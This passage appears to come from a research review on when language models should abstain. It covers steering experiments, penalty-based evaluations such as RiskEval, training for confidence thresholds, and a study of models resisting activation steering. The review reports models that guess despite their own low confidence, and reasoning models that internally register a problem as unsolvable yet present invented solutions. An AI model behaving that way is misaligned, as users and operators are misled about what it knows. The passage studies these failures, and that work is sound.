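| Model | Correct when forced to answer | Abstained when allowed | Correct when it chose to answer | Fitted threshold | Implied L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 63.7% | 56.6% | 69.1% | 77% | 3.3 |
| DeepSeek 671B | 67.7% | 82.0% | 76.7% | 74% | 2.9 |
| Qwen 80B | 65.8% | 43.8% | 71.4% | 68% | 2.1 |
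| Gemma 3 27B | 55.1% | 27.2% | 57.1% | 38% | 0.6 |

Under the same prompt, Gemma behaved as if the penalty for a wrong answer were smaller than the reward for a right one, while GPT-4o behaved as if the penalty were over three times the reward. GPT-4o's figure is doubtful, though. It is based on a threshold of 77%, from a fit that accounts for each question's difficulty as well as confidence. The fit that uses confidence alone gives a threshold of 56%, for an L of 1.3, and holding difficulty at its average should not move the threshold by 20 points.

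Kumaran and colleagues also checked whether something other than confidence could explain the abstentions. They measured how often GPT-4o got each question right over 20 runs, how closely Wikipedia articles matched the question, and ten numbers summarising its topic and wording. Confidence had about ten times the effect of any of these. The ten numbers were a fairly crude control, since they captured only 23% of the variation in the representation they came from. Confidence left much of GPT-4o's behaviour unexplained, with a pseudo-R² (a measure of fit that is 1 for perfect predictions) of 0.11.

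### Confidence and policy

The formula separates two stages. The model first forms an answer with some degree of confidence, and then a policy, described by T and τ, turns that confidence into a decision. Either stage can cause the same bad outcome. If the travel assistant is 95% confident in Sydney, the fault is in its confidence, and a threshold strict enough to block this answer would also make it abstain on many good ones. If it is 30% confident in Sydney and fills in the form anyway, it needs a different policy.

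The first two phases show that low confidence and abstention go together, but not that one causes the other. So in the third phase, the researchers tried to change Gemma's confidence by activation steering. For each question that Gemma had answered correctly when it could have abstained, they calculated a margin, which is the probability of its best answer minus the probability of the abstain option. They then averaged Gemma's activations at the end of the prompt over 25 high-margin questions and over 25 low-margin ones, and used the difference between the two averages as the steering direction. They steered Gemma both ways along this direction, at several strengths, on 500 other questions.

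Without steering, Gemma abstained on 28.2% of the questions. Averaged over steering at layers 30 to 40, it abstained on 66.5% with the strongest push towards low confidence and 7.0% with the strongest push towards high confidence. Its accuracy on the questions it answered was 59.2% at the low-confidence extreme and fell to 53.7% at the high-confidence extreme, as it answered questions it would otherwise have left.

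Steering might have changed Gemma's confidence, its policy or both. The researchers separated these effects using mediation analysis, which estimates how much of a cause's effect passes through an intermediate variable, or mediator. The first mediator was the change in the margin, which they took to represent confidence. The second was the change in how likely Gemma was to abstain at a given level of confidence, which represented policy. For each, they multiplied steering's effect on the mediator by the mediator's effect on abstention. The results are in log-odds, the scale on which this kind of regression adds up effects.

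| Route from steering to abstention | Effect | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Through the change in margin ("confidence") | −0.55 | 67.1% |
| Through the change in policy | −0.22 | 26.2% |
| Neither | −0.32 | 39% |
| Total, estimated separately | −0.82 | 100% |

The shares add up to 132%. The researchers attribute the excess to the non-linear scale and still consider the comparison between the routes meaningful. They conclude that steering works mainly by changing confidence.

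### What the steering changed

This conclusion has a problem, because the margin includes the abstain option. On the 25 low-margin questions, Gemma gave its best answer an average probability of 0.29 and the abstain option 0.27, so it was close to abstaining. On the high-margin questions, the averages were 0.64 and 0.12. The direction therefore runs from nearly abstaining to clearly answering. Pushing Gemma along it would change how often it abstained even if the direction captured only a tendency to pick the fifth option.

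The same difficulty is worse in the mediation analysis. Gemma always outputs the most probable option, so it abstains exactly when its margin is below zero. The first mediator is the change in that margin under steering. Adding this change to the unsteered margin gives the steered margin, whose sign is the outcome the mediator is supposed to explain, so we would expect a large share of the effect to pass through it. The policy mediator isn't independent of the outcome either, because the researchers calculated it from curves fitted to the abstentions.

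Looking only at the probability of Gemma's best answer would not solve this, because the five probabilities must add up to one. Suppose the four answers have probabilities of 0.40, 0.10, 0.05 and 0.05, and the abstain option has 0.40. If steering only cuts the abstain option to 0.10, the best answer rises to 0.60, which looks like greater confidence even though the best answer still has two thirds of the probability shared among the four answers. That share would be a fairer mediator. Kumaran and colleagues excluded the abstain option in this way when they compared confidence between phases, but not in the mediation analysis.

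The steering result is good evidence that a direction inside Gemma controls abstention, but weaker evidence that Gemma's confidence in its answer controls it. The split of 67.1% to 26.2% is also weak evidence of how much confidence matters relative to policy.

A later experiment in Kumaran (2026), *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, avoids the first problem. A model answers a question and rates its answer without being told that it will be able to abstain. Later it sees its answer again and chooses between showing it to a user and saying "I don't know". For Gemma 4, a newer model, Kumaran recorded the activations just after the answer, built one direction from the model's ratings and another from the probabilities of the options, and then removed from each direction what it shared with the other.

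Steering Gemma 4 towards low rated confidence made it abstain more often than its usual rate of about 15%, and steering along the direction based on probabilities also changed how often it abstained. Neither direction can simply encode a preference for the abstain option, because the model had no such option when Kumaran recorded the activations. He tried this steering only on Gemma 4. In Gemma 3, the two original directions were too similar to separate usefully.

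### Confidence in what?

This is better evidence that an internal signal drives abstention, but the signal is not quite the c in the rule. Kumaran and colleagues had already found that models' ratings of their own answers helped predict abstention in all four models, even after controlling for the option probabilities. But the ratings poorly distinguished right answers from wrong ones, with AUROCs of 0.53 to 0.60, compared with 0.63 to 0.75 for the probabilities.

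Kumaran compared how well the ratings predicted whether the answer was correct with how well they predicted whether the model would later stand by it rather than abstain. Across eight models, including four that reason before answering, the AUROC was on average 0.16 higher for standing by the answer. This could happen even if the ratings were simply estimates of correctness, because a model that decides by comparing its rating with a threshold makes decisions that are easy to predict from the rating. Kumaran therefore examined the part of the ratings that the option probabilities did not explain. In the four models that answered without reasoning, that part still predicted abstention (median AUROC 0.64) but predicted correctness no better than chance (median AUROC 0.49).

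Gemma 4's activations showed the same separation. A linear probe applied just after the model answered could predict whether it would later abstain with an AUROC of 0.94, but could predict whether the answer was right with an AUROC of only 0.66. The directions for abstention and correctness were almost exactly perpendicular. If the travel assistant works like this, its reported confidence in Sydney may mostly reflect how likely it is to keep that answer instead of abstaining. The threshold rule would then accept false answers that the model is likely to keep.

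### Telling a model where to draw the line

In the fourth phase, Kumaran and colleagues tried to change the models' policy without changing their confidence. They told the models to estimate silently how likely their answer was to be correct, and to ask for help instead of answering if the estimate was below T%. They repeated all the questions with T set to each multiple of 10 from 0 to 100. A model that had 80% confidence in its answer and followed the instruction perfectly would start to abstain when T passed 80.

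GPT-4o abstained more as the instructed confidence threshold, T, rose, but it didn't switch from answering to abstaining where its confidence, C, equaled T. The fitted point at which it abstained half the time was T = 1.80 × C − 97.6, with both T and C in percentage points. At 80% confidence, that point is 46%, so GPT-4o abstained half the time when it was 80% sure and had been told to answer if at least 46% sure. Abstention also increased gradually, rising only from 50% to 73% at that confidence when the threshold rose from 46% to 77%.

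| Model | Weight on its own confidence | Halfway point at 80% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect follower | 1.00 | 80% |
| DeepSeek 671B | 1.05 | 76% |
| Qwen 80B | 1.49 | 67% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.66 | 54% |
| GPT-4o | 1.80 | 46% |

These halfway points leave out the fitted effect of difficulty, so they describe only the hardest questions, where DeepSeek looks nearly perfect. On a question of average difficulty, DeepSeek's coefficients put its halfway point at about 96%, so it answered too readily. GPT-4o was cautious, but each ten-point rise in the threshold raised its accuracy on the questions it answered by only about 1.1 percentage points.

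The researchers argue that the instructions changed the policy but left the underlying confidence mostly unchanged, because confidence from the first phase still predicted abstention in the fourth. But they measured that confidence before giving the instructions, so the instructions could not have altered it. Confidence measured during the fourth phase did change with the threshold, which they interpret as a result of the decision rather than its cause. They may be right, but the measurements can't confirm this because, as in the steering experiment, the combined probability of the answers has to fall whenever the probability of abstaining rises. There is more direct support for their argument that confidence stayed mostly the same: GPT-4o still ranked its original choice highest among the four answers in 81.6% of cases.

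### Dependence on wording

The first version of the threshold prompt hardly worked on Gemma, which abstained on under 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%, and on about a third above that. The researchers had another model write 20 paraphrases. At a threshold of 100%, 13 of them made Gemma abstain more than 80% of the time, and the researchers used the one that made it abstain every time. Testing a prompt at 100% is a reasonable way to check whether the model has understood the instruction, since no answer can be more than 100% certain. But Gemma's results come from a prompt selected because it worked, and the seven paraphrases that worked less well gave the same instruction.

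They also tested Llama 3.1 70B, but left it out of the analysis because it abstained on only 4% of questions in the second phase. That left little variation for a regression to explain, but the exclusion means the finding that confidence guided abstention in every model covers only models that abstained often enough to analyze. Llama might have had good confidence estimates and answered regardless. The cautious tone of the second-phase prompt also affected abstention. When Kumaran later removed a similar warning, abstention rates fell.

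An operator who writes "only submit the form if you are 90% sure" into the travel assistant's instructions therefore needs to test that exact sentence on the model they are using. The assistant's confidence about Sydney may be appropriately low, and it may still submit the form because of the instruction's wording.

### Training the policy

The alternative is to train a model to follow whatever threshold it receives. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He et al., 2026) explains why an earlier attempt failed even though it rewarded models according to the correct rule. The training method has a model answer a question several times, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, and divides the difference by the group's standard deviation, which measures how spread out the rewards are.

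Suppose a model answers four times and gets two right and two wrong. If the penalty L for a wrong answer is 1, the rewards are 1, 1, −1 and −1, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation gives +1 for the right answers and −1 for the wrong ones. If L is 9, the average is −4 and the standard deviation is 5, but the results are still +1 and −1 because the division cancels the larger penalty. The size of the penalty matters only in groups that contain right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, and these were rare.

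He and colleagues dropped the division. Without it, the penalty grows without limit as the threshold approaches 100%, and questions with high thresholds dominate the training. They therefore gradually shrank all the rewards for high thresholds during training. Multiplying the rewards for right answers, wrong answers and abstentions by the same positive number doesn't change which choice is best, so the threshold stays the same.

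The resulting model has 4 billion weights. As the threshold in its prompt rose from 10% to 90%, its abstention rate across eight sets of questions rose from about 19% to 49%, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%. The behavior of models trained with the earlier method barely changed as the threshold rose.

At a threshold of 90%, the model's answers averaged 81% accuracy. If its confidence had been accurate and it had followed the rule exactly, they would have averaged at least 90%. Training had taught the model to adjust its behavior to instructions, but at the strictest settings it was still overconfident, or still answered some questions when its confidence was below the threshold.

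## When models answer although their own confidence says they should not

People who deploy an assistant often know more about how much harm a mistake would do than about how confident the assistant should be before it acts. They could tell the travel assistant that a misdirected application does ten times as much harm as a correct one does good, and let it decide when to ask. If the assistant uses its confidence to decide, it should ask more often as the harm grows.

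### Higher penalties, same behaviour

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, tested this on ten models with a procedure they call RiskEval. The prompt set the scoring at one point for a correct answer, zero for abstaining and minus L points for a wrong answer, with L ranging from 0.1 to 100. It also asked for the model's best answer and a numerical confidence. The questions came from GSM8K (school arithmetic), GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) and Humanity's Last Exam (very hard questions from experts in many fields).

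By the threshold rule, a model should answer at 50% confidence or more when the penalty L is 1, and only at 99% or more when L is 100. The models' abstention rates hardly changed as L increased. Their stated confidence stayed the same, as it should, because a larger penalty doesn't make an answer less likely to be right. In a second prompt, Wang and colleagues told the models to use their confidence to decide whether to abstain, but this made almost no difference.

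They measured the failure in two ways. Policy consistency is the share of questions on which a model does what the rule prescribes for the confidence it states. Regret is the expected score that a model gives up, by its own estimate, when it departs from the rule. Divided by 1 + L so that different penalties can be compared, it is

regret = |c − L/(1 + L)| if the decision breaks the rule, and 0 otherwise

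where c is the stated confidence. A model that answers with 67% confidence when L is 10 should expect to lose 0.33 × 10 − 0.67 = 2.63 points. Dividing by 11 gives 0.24, the distance between 67% and the threshold of 91%.

The table gives results for five of the models on Humanity's Last Exam, averaged over penalties of 10 and above. Scores are divided by 1 + L, where L is the penalty, so at L = 10 a right answer adds 0.09 and a wrong one subtracts 0.91. For the last column, the researchers, not the models, applied the rule to each model's stated confidence.

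| Model | Stated confidence | Policy consistency | Regret | Score by its own choices | Score under the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89% | 40% | 0.084 | −0.517 | −0.169 |
| GPT-5-mini | 67% | 26% | 0.159 | −0.537 | −0.087 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (reasoning) | 76% | 12% | 0.174 | −0.610 | −0.033 |
| GPT-5-nano | 51% | 19% | 0.368 | −0.688 | −0.004 |
| Qwen3-Next (reasoning) | 94% | 49% | 0.025 | −0.790 | −0.369 |

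For GPT-5-mini, the external rule removed more than four fifths of the loss. But a model that abstained on every question would have scored zero, which is better than any of the ten models did with or without the rule. The rule relies on the models' stated confidence, which was badly calibrated, so it limits the losses without making the remaining answers safe. Wang and colleagues sorted the answers into ten groups by confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy, which was 58 percentage points for GPT-5-mini.

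GPT-5-nano got closest to zero probably because its confidence was so low that the rule withheld nearly all its answers. On GPQA, at the same penalties, its score under the rule was 0.000. Low regret can also mislead, because it is calculated from the model's own confidence, even when that confidence is wrong. A model that was certain of everything would have no regret however often it was wrong. On Humanity's Last Exam, Qwen had the lowest regret of all ten models but one of the worse scores. The rule can also discard good answers. GPT-5-nano was underconfident on school arithmetic, and the rule slightly lowered its score there, from 0.434 to 0.425 on average over all penalties.

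### Why a stated threshold works better

Kumaran and colleagues told models to ask for help when their confidence was below T%, and the models abstained more as T rose. Wang and colleagues gave their models a penalty for wrong answers but no confidence threshold. To follow the rule, a model had to work out that a penalty of 10 calls for 91% confidence, estimate its own confidence before committing to an answer, and compare the two.

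The prompts also differed in other ways that probably matter. Wang and colleagues' prompt asked for a best answer, which itself encourages answering. Kumaran and colleagues used four-option questions, and for Gemma they chose the instruction's wording because it worked. Most of the models were different too. Repeating RiskEval with the threshold printed beside the penalty would show how much of the failure comes from having to work out the threshold. Until someone does that, the result supports the conclusion that these models did not become more cautious when told the penalty but not the threshold, which is narrower than concluding that models can't use their confidence.

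Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that the confidence a model writes down may differ from whatever drives its decision. If so, a model with low policy consistency might still be following some internal estimate, but an operator who can see only the written number could not predict when the model will abstain.

### Irrelevant figures that prompt an answer

A model may also be more likely to answer when its prompt contains material that looks relevant. Aggarwal (2026), in *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act*, asked 12 models whether a share price would be higher in ten trading days, which is close to a coin flip. A model could give the client a probability, search the web for information available up to that day, or decline because nobody could know. Aggarwal counted giving a probability as a commitment.

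The models committed to an answer in 6.5% of cases when they saw only the question, 14.8% when they also saw two prices, and 54.0% when they saw a full panel of trading indicators. The rate was 3.5% when the panel belonged to a different company, so their responses did depend on the company label.

In another experiment, with 24 events, Aggarwal replaced the figures in the panel with ones from other dates, adjusted so that nothing looked inconsistent.

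| What the panel contained | Commitment |
|---|---|
| Price, recent change and two indicators, all real | 24.5% |
| Full panel, all real | 37.6% |
| Full panel, real prices but false indicators | 38.3% |
| Full panel, every figure false | 36.8% |

False figures raised commitment about as much as real ones. The first row already includes a smaller panel, although Aggarwal sometimes describes it as having none, so the comparison shows the effect of enlarging the panel rather than adding one.

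Three Claude models produced nearly all of the average effect. Together they committed on 1.4% of the small panels and 40.3% of the full ones, whether the figures were all real or all false. Three other models committed almost every time, two responded weakly and four never committed, though one of those four mostly gave replies that Aggarwal's software couldn't read. A model's susceptibility also depended on the questions. In this experiment, Claude Haiku 4.5 committed on 46% of the full panels of real figures and Claude Opus 4.8 on 12.5%. In another set of questions, about cryptocurrency, sport and weather, Haiku committed on none and Opus on 86%.

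The term "commitment" makes most of these answers sound worse than they were. It covers even a reply of exactly 50%, and only 7.5% of responses to the full panel in the first experiment gave a probability at least 15 points away from 50%. A client who hears "about 55%" has not been badly misled. The forecasts still did somewhat worse than always saying 50% would have. Their Brier score (the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome) was 0.281, compared with 0.250. However, the models agreed with one another on most cases, so a few turns in the market could explain much of that difference.

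The better evidence of a know-act gap comes from a test in which Aggarwal told the models to judge first whether the answer could be known. They judged that it could not in 90% of the full-panel cases, and almost never committed to an answer after doing so. Overall commitment fell from 54.0% to 10.2%, compared with 47.6% under an equally long instruction to be thorough and diligent. In a separate test, the models answered nearly every question that a panel did settle, with 99.9% accuracy, so they could read the panels. They could make this judgment but mostly did not use it unless the prompt made them state it before acting.

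The travel assistant might likewise become more likely to fill in an address after reading an official-looking page of Sydney postcodes and opening hours, even though none of that information helps identify the capital. Searching does not necessarily make a model more careful. *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026), a study of four open models, found that one of them, Nemotron, committed to an answer in 98.6% of responses when the supplied evidence was neutral and 99.2% when it was partial. Partial evidence also made the models less likely to repeat a suggested answer when they did commit. Evidence could therefore change Nemotron's answer, but the model hardly ever abstained. Other models abstained more.

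### How scoring teaches models to guess

Most tests reward guessing because they don't deduct points for wrong answers, and *Why Language Models Hallucinate* argues that this is why false answers survive the later stages of training. The first stage produces some errors however tests are scored, because a model can't always distinguish true statements from plausible false ones. Developers then train and select models by their test results, which favours the ones that guess. The paper recommends changing how the tests that dominate public rankings are scored, because adding a few hallucination tests would change little while those tests still reward guessing.

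Rankings have begun to change, though not by much. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, gave 10% of the weight in its main index to accuracy on a factual test and 5% to avoiding wrong answers on it. The 5% deters guessing more than its size suggests, because the company measures wrong answers as a share of the questions a model did not get right. If a model gets 68 of 100 questions right, one more wrong answer instead of an abstention lowers its index score by about 0.16 points, while one more right answer raises it by about 0.10 through accuracy. But half of the index is coding and science tasks, on which a failed attempt appears to score no lower than no attempt.

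The incentive may be stronger for models trained to reason at length, because that training usually rewards correct final answers to answerable problems. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 sets of questions, including some with false premises, missing details or no known answer. Finetuning for reasoning made abstention 24% worse on average, even in mathematics and science, and larger models were little better than smaller ones. The models date from mid-2025 or earlier, so the figure may not hold for current ones.

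Reasoning models don't seem to answer unsolvable problems only because they fail to recognize them. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found that they register internally that a problem has no solution but do not say so. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) used one probe for whether a model registers a mathematical problem as solvable and another for whether it is about to present the problem as solvable. On unsolvable problems, the second probe's readings differed more between invented solutions and abstentions than the first's did. Stronger hints in the prompt that a problem might be unsolvable increased abstention while causing few refusals of solvable problems. Both results suggest that much of the fault lies in how models decide whether to answer, which is what rewards for guessing would make worse.

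None of this proves that scoring caused the behaviour. The training experiment by He and colleagues is closer to a direct test. Changing the reward changed how often their model abstained, though it still answered too readily at strict thresholds.

### Scores when wrong answers cost points

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* is a factual test that subtracts a point for each wrong answer and nothing for declining. At the start of November 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest score, 54 out of 100, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Fable had the highest accuracy, at 68%. Its score was 22 points lower than its accuracy, so it answered about 22% of the questions wrongly and left only about 10% unanswered or partly answered. Of the questions it did not get right, Fable answered about 70% wrongly, compared with 11% for Carbon.

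These figures are enough to work out how the two models would score under other penalties, if they behaved in the same way.

| | Claude Fable 5.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers per 100 questions | 68 | 59 |
| Wrong answers per 100 questions | 22 | 5 |
| Score with no penalty (L = 0) | 68 | 59 |
| Score at L = 1 | 46 | 54 |
| Score at L = 3 | 2 | 45 |
| Score at L = 9 | −130 | 18 |

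Carbon does better whenever the penalty for a wrong answer is more than about half the reward for a right one. At a penalty of L = 9, Fable would do far worse than a model that never answered. Fable might well answer less often if told about a penalty that large, but the older models in RiskEval did not.

Strong models can therefore decline much of what they don't know. Another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, gave wrong answers to only 4% of the questions it failed to get right. That rate has to be read alongside accuracy, because any model can reach a low rate by declining almost everything. On an earlier version of the test, Artificial Analysis reported the lowest rate, 1%, for a very small model, MiniCPM5-1B.

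### Hedging instead of declining

Stricter scoring encourages models to withhold more answers, and some of those answers are right. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, simulated a well-calibrated model that gets 25% of questions wrong. To bring its errors down to 5%, it had to discard 52% of its correct answers, because its right and wrong answers often had similar confidence. Its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.71, and most of the published figures they reviewed for factual questions lie between 0.70 and 0.85. Even at 0.85, the model would lose 28% of its correct answers. The loss drops below 5% only at an AUROC of about 0.95.

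They conclude that developers should stop treating answering and declining as the only options. They propose "faithful uncertainty", in which the wording of an answer reflects how likely the model is to give a conflicting answer if asked again. For example, a model that names one city in six of ten attempts and other cities in the remaining four would give the first city as a tentative answer. The model needs access only to its own uncertainty, not to the truth, and they consider this a more tractable problem. They describe faithful uncertainty as one part of metacognition, the ability to be aware of one's own uncertainty and act on it.

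One objection is that users prefer decisive answers. Yona and colleagues reply that a model can mark only the doubtful part of an answer, such as a date or a line of code. Another objection is that better probes might find an internal signal that separates right answers from wrong ones. Yona and colleagues doubt that such a signal exists for obscure facts, because truth probes generalise poorly. They add that training a model to express doubt accurately is difficult, because a dataset of expressions of doubt is fixed but what the model knows changes as it trains. The model can therefore learn to say "I'm not sure" about things it knows.

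Progress on this problem has been limited. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* found that reasoning does not automatically make a model's wording match its internal confidence, and that prompts that help other models do this don't help reasoning models do it.

The proposal has a more basic weakness for known-false content, because repeating a question only reveals doubt that makes the answers vary. The travel assistant writes "Sydney" every time, so by this definition it is certain, and writing the sentence without a hedge would be faithful to its internal state, even though it answers "Canberra" in a separate chat. The pessimism about separating right answers from wrong ones applies less to known-false claims, though, since by definition some test already shows them to be false.

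Hedging also helps only if a reader can use it. An address field needs one definite city, and a postal clerk can't act on "possibly Sydney". Yona and colleagues argue that an agent should use its uncertainty to decide when to search and how far to trust what it finds. For the travel assistant, that would mean looking up the capital or asking the user before it fills in the field.

### Decision rules and better confidence

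An external rule, like the one Wang and colleagues applied, requires no change to the model. The operator's software collects the model's answer and its stated confidence, and discards the answer if the confidence is too low. How well this works depends on how reliable the stated confidence is, so developers need a way to measure whether it is reliable enough for such decisions.

Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *BAS*, propose one, the Behavioral Alignment Score. They imagine applying the threshold rule to the same answer at every threshold t from 0 to 1, with the matching penalty t/(1 − t) for an error. If the model states a confidence s, the rule lets the answer through at every threshold up to s. Adding up the gains or losses over those thresholds gives

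- s, if the answer is right
- s + ln(1 − s), if it is wrong

A wrong answer scores −0.19 at 50% confidence, −1.40 at 90% and −3.62 at 99%. A model gets the highest expected score, s + (1 − p) ln(1 − s), when its stated confidence s equals its true chance p of being right.

All 12 models that Wu and colleagues tested had average scores below zero on SimpleQA, the factual questions that Kumaran and colleagues also used, and above zero on multiple-choice medical questions. The score can reveal dangers that average calibration error misses. A Llama model and a Mistral model both had an average calibration error of about 68% on SimpleQA, but the Llama model scored −2.97 and the Mistral model −1.26 because the Llama model was more often nearly certain of wrong answers.

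Two simple changes greatly improved the Llama model's score. Asking it for three possible answers with a probability for each raised the score to −0.25. Recalibrating its confidence, by replacing each stated level with the accuracy observed at that level on other questions, raised it to 0.02. But the model got 19.4% of the questions right, and reporting 19.4% confidence every time would also have scored 0.02 (0.194 + 0.806 × ln(0.806)). Recalibration therefore removed the extreme overconfidence but apparently did little to show which answers to trust. Under a strict external rule, the recalibrated confidence would protect the user mainly by causing almost all answers to be withheld.

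BAS also doesn't measure what a model decides. It assumes that something applies the threshold rule correctly, so a model could have an excellent score and still answer every question in RiskEval. An operator who leaves the decision to the model needs to measure policy consistency as well.

### Training models to hold back

Training is meant to make the model apply the rule itself. One way is to give different rewards for right answers, wrong answers and abstentions. He and colleagues did this, and a method called TruthRL does it with a three-level reward. Another way is to score the confidence the model states. BAS could in principle serve as such a reward, since a model maximises it by stating its confidence honestly, but Wu and colleagues used it only for evaluation.

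Aggarwal trained a Qwen model with 3 billion weights on 540 examples instead of rewards. The examples were mostly about dice, coins, jars and timers. Some of the unanswerable ones included an irrelevant panel of figures. Aggarwal matched these with examples in which the panel did settle the question, so that the model could not learn to decline whenever it saw a panel. The trained model never committed to an answer on the original 40 questions about share prices, even with the full panel, where the larger models had committed in 54.0% of cases. Because there were only 40 questions, its real rate could still be as high as about 9%.

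The model declined none of 48 answerable questions about the future, such as whether an alarm set for 25 minutes from now will ring before the hour. It declined all 54 unanswerable questions about the present, such as what number a covered die shows, so it had not just learned to refuse questions about the future. Some of its restraint was of little use, however, because when given two share prices, it responded to 27 of the 40 questions by calling for a web search that could not have found the answer.

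The training worked reliably only when the models could reason in their replies. When one test's prompt allowed only a decision and a probability, the trained models stopped reasoning, and their accuracy on answerable questions fell from at least 89% to between 46% and 78%. Most versions still rarely committed on unanswerable questions, though many called for pointless searches instead of declining. But one version, trained on 516 of the cases, committed on all 48 unpredictable cryptocurrency and weather questions, and its probabilities averaged 18.5 points away from 50%. The larger models had averaged 7.7 points away with the full panel.

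Many agents work in this kind of format because the software around them accepts only a tool name and a few fields. A travel assistant that has learned to withhold answers in conversation may still put Sydney in a field that accepts only an address. Aggarwal's results suggest having the software first request a short judgment on whether the assistant knows where the application should go, and open the address field only if the answer is yes.

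## Returning to the task while an outside disturbance continues

The false sentence about Sydney reappears whenever Australia comes up, so the travel assistant has to do its task despite it. Researchers can create a more extreme version of this problem with activation steering. They push a model towards an unrelated subject at every word it writes, and test whether it can return to the question while the push continues.

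McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, did this with five models:

1. They asked 38 everyday questions, such as how to add two fractions or fold a fitted sheet.
2. They picked at random one of the features that a sparse autoencoder finds in activations. They left out features that the question itself would activate and, where the features had labels, those with abstract ones.
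3. They added the feature's direction to the model's activations at every token of the answer. They set the strength separately for each feature, aiming for an average score of 30 out of 100 on the model's first attempt.
4. Another model, Claude 4.5 Haiku, acted as judge. It counted a new attempt wherever the steered model explicitly started over, for example with "Wait, that's not right", and scored each attempt from 0 to 100.

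While being steered, Llama 3.3, with 70 billion weights, started over in 7.4% of 4,877 answers. In 3.8% of answers, it started over and its last attempt scored higher than its first. Each of the four smaller models did this in less than 1% of answers, but they also differed from the large model in training, so size may not be the reason. Without steering, no model started over in any of 7,892 answers. When the large model was steered with directions taken from Wikipedia articles, it started over and improved its score in 3.6% of answers, a similar rate, so the restarts don't depend on using a sparse autoencoder.

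In one example, the model was asked how to calculate probability while being steered with a feature about positions of the human body. It began by discussing standing, sitting and lying, then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and explained probability. The judge gave the first attempt 0 and the second 75. The second attempt still contained a stray reference to Snell's law, which describes how light bends, so the steering still had some effect.

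### Off-topic content and false content

Every sentence in a passage about body positions could be true, and a model only has to compare the passage with the question to see that it is off topic. The Sydney sentence is on topic and fits naturally into a visa application, so the model has to use what it knows about Australia to recognize the error. The experiment can show whether a model is able to work against a continuing disturbance, but not how often it would do so when the disturbance is a known-false claim.

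The choice of features probably also made the drift easier to notice. McKenzie and colleagues left out abstract features because models struggle to recognise steering with them as abnormal.

### Noticing the drift and resisting it

A model might start over because it detects the interference in its activations or because it reads what it has just written. To find out which, McKenzie and colleagues took the first 500 to 2,000 characters of steered, off-topic answers and had the same model continue them without steering. It started over in 7.0% to 13.5% of cases, compared with 2% to 3% when it answered the same questions with steering throughout. Reading off-topic text is therefore enough to cause a restart, even when there is no interference to detect.

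The rates of restarting aren't quite comparable, because the researchers needed long off-topic passages and so excluded questions on which the steered model had corrected itself early. The share of restarts that improved the answer is more informative. It was about 95% with the steering off and only about 50% with it on. The model could evidently answer these questions, but the continued steering often stopped it from doing so, even after it had announced a correction.

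Once a model has written some on-topic text, that text may keep the rest of the answer on topic without the model actively resisting the disturbance. McKenzie and colleagues tested this on 447 episodes in which the model had corrected itself, scoring text it wrote under steering in three situations.

| What the steered model wrote | Average score |
|---|---|
| An answer with no text supplied | 8.7 |
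| A continuation of on-topic text written without steering | 30.4 |
| Its own text after correcting itself | 54.5 |

Supplied text as long as the model's own corrected text accounted for slightly less than half of the improvement. McKenzie and colleagues see the rest as the main thing to explain. The model's own correction may just be a stronger reminder of the question than ordinary on-topic text, or correcting itself may activate something that counteracts the steering.

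Some of the remaining gap may simply be a selection effect. By the paper's definition, the correction improved the answer in all of these episodes, while the continuations of supplied text were new and could turn out well or badly. Sampling several new continuations from just after each restart, and scoring all of them, would show how much of the gap comes from selection.

### Attempting a correction and achieving one

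McKenzie and colleagues also looked for features that contribute to the restarts. They paired the large model's normal answers with the right questions and then with the wrong ones, and found 26 features whose activity differed between the two. They set these features to zero during steering and, for comparison, did the same with random features that were about equally active. In a separate test, they added to the question an instruction to stop and get back on track if the model noticed itself going off topic.

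| Condition, all with steering | Started over | Started over and improved | Share of restarts that improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| No other change | 7.4% | 3.8% | 51% |
| 26 features removed | 5.5% | 2.8% | 51% |
| Random features removed | 7.9% | 4.2% | 53% |
| Instruction to monitor itself | 31.7% | 14.8% | 47% |

Removing the 26 features cut restarts by a quarter, so they contribute to restarting. They aren't simply detectors of off-topic text, since about half of them were no more active on off-topic answers than on relevant ones. The researchers repeated the test with 20 new questions, but the repeat was too small to add much evidence. The model improved its answer in about 12 of 239 cases with the features intact and 9 of 238 without them.

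The instruction made the model start over more than four times as often, but each restart was no more likely to help. First attempts scored about the same with the instruction as without it, so the model still drifted as badly. McKenzie and colleagues tried six such instructions and reported the one that raised scores most on average, so other wordings may raise them less.

Training had a similar effect. The researchers had Claude write examples in which an assistant explaining, say, how to add fractions switched to Roman aqueducts, admitted the mistake and then explained fractions. They finetuned a Llama model with 8 billion weights on these examples, using only the part from the admission onwards so that the model wouldn't learn to go off topic. With more of these examples in the training data, the steered model started over more often, but the share of restarts that improved the answer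 stayed flat.

The model corrected itself successfully more often, but only because it tried more often. An evaluator who counted admissions of error would have wrongly concluded that it was getting better at correcting itself. The training did not include steering, so the model never practised answering while being steered. McKenzie and colleagues suggest trying training with steering next.

### Reporting an injected concept

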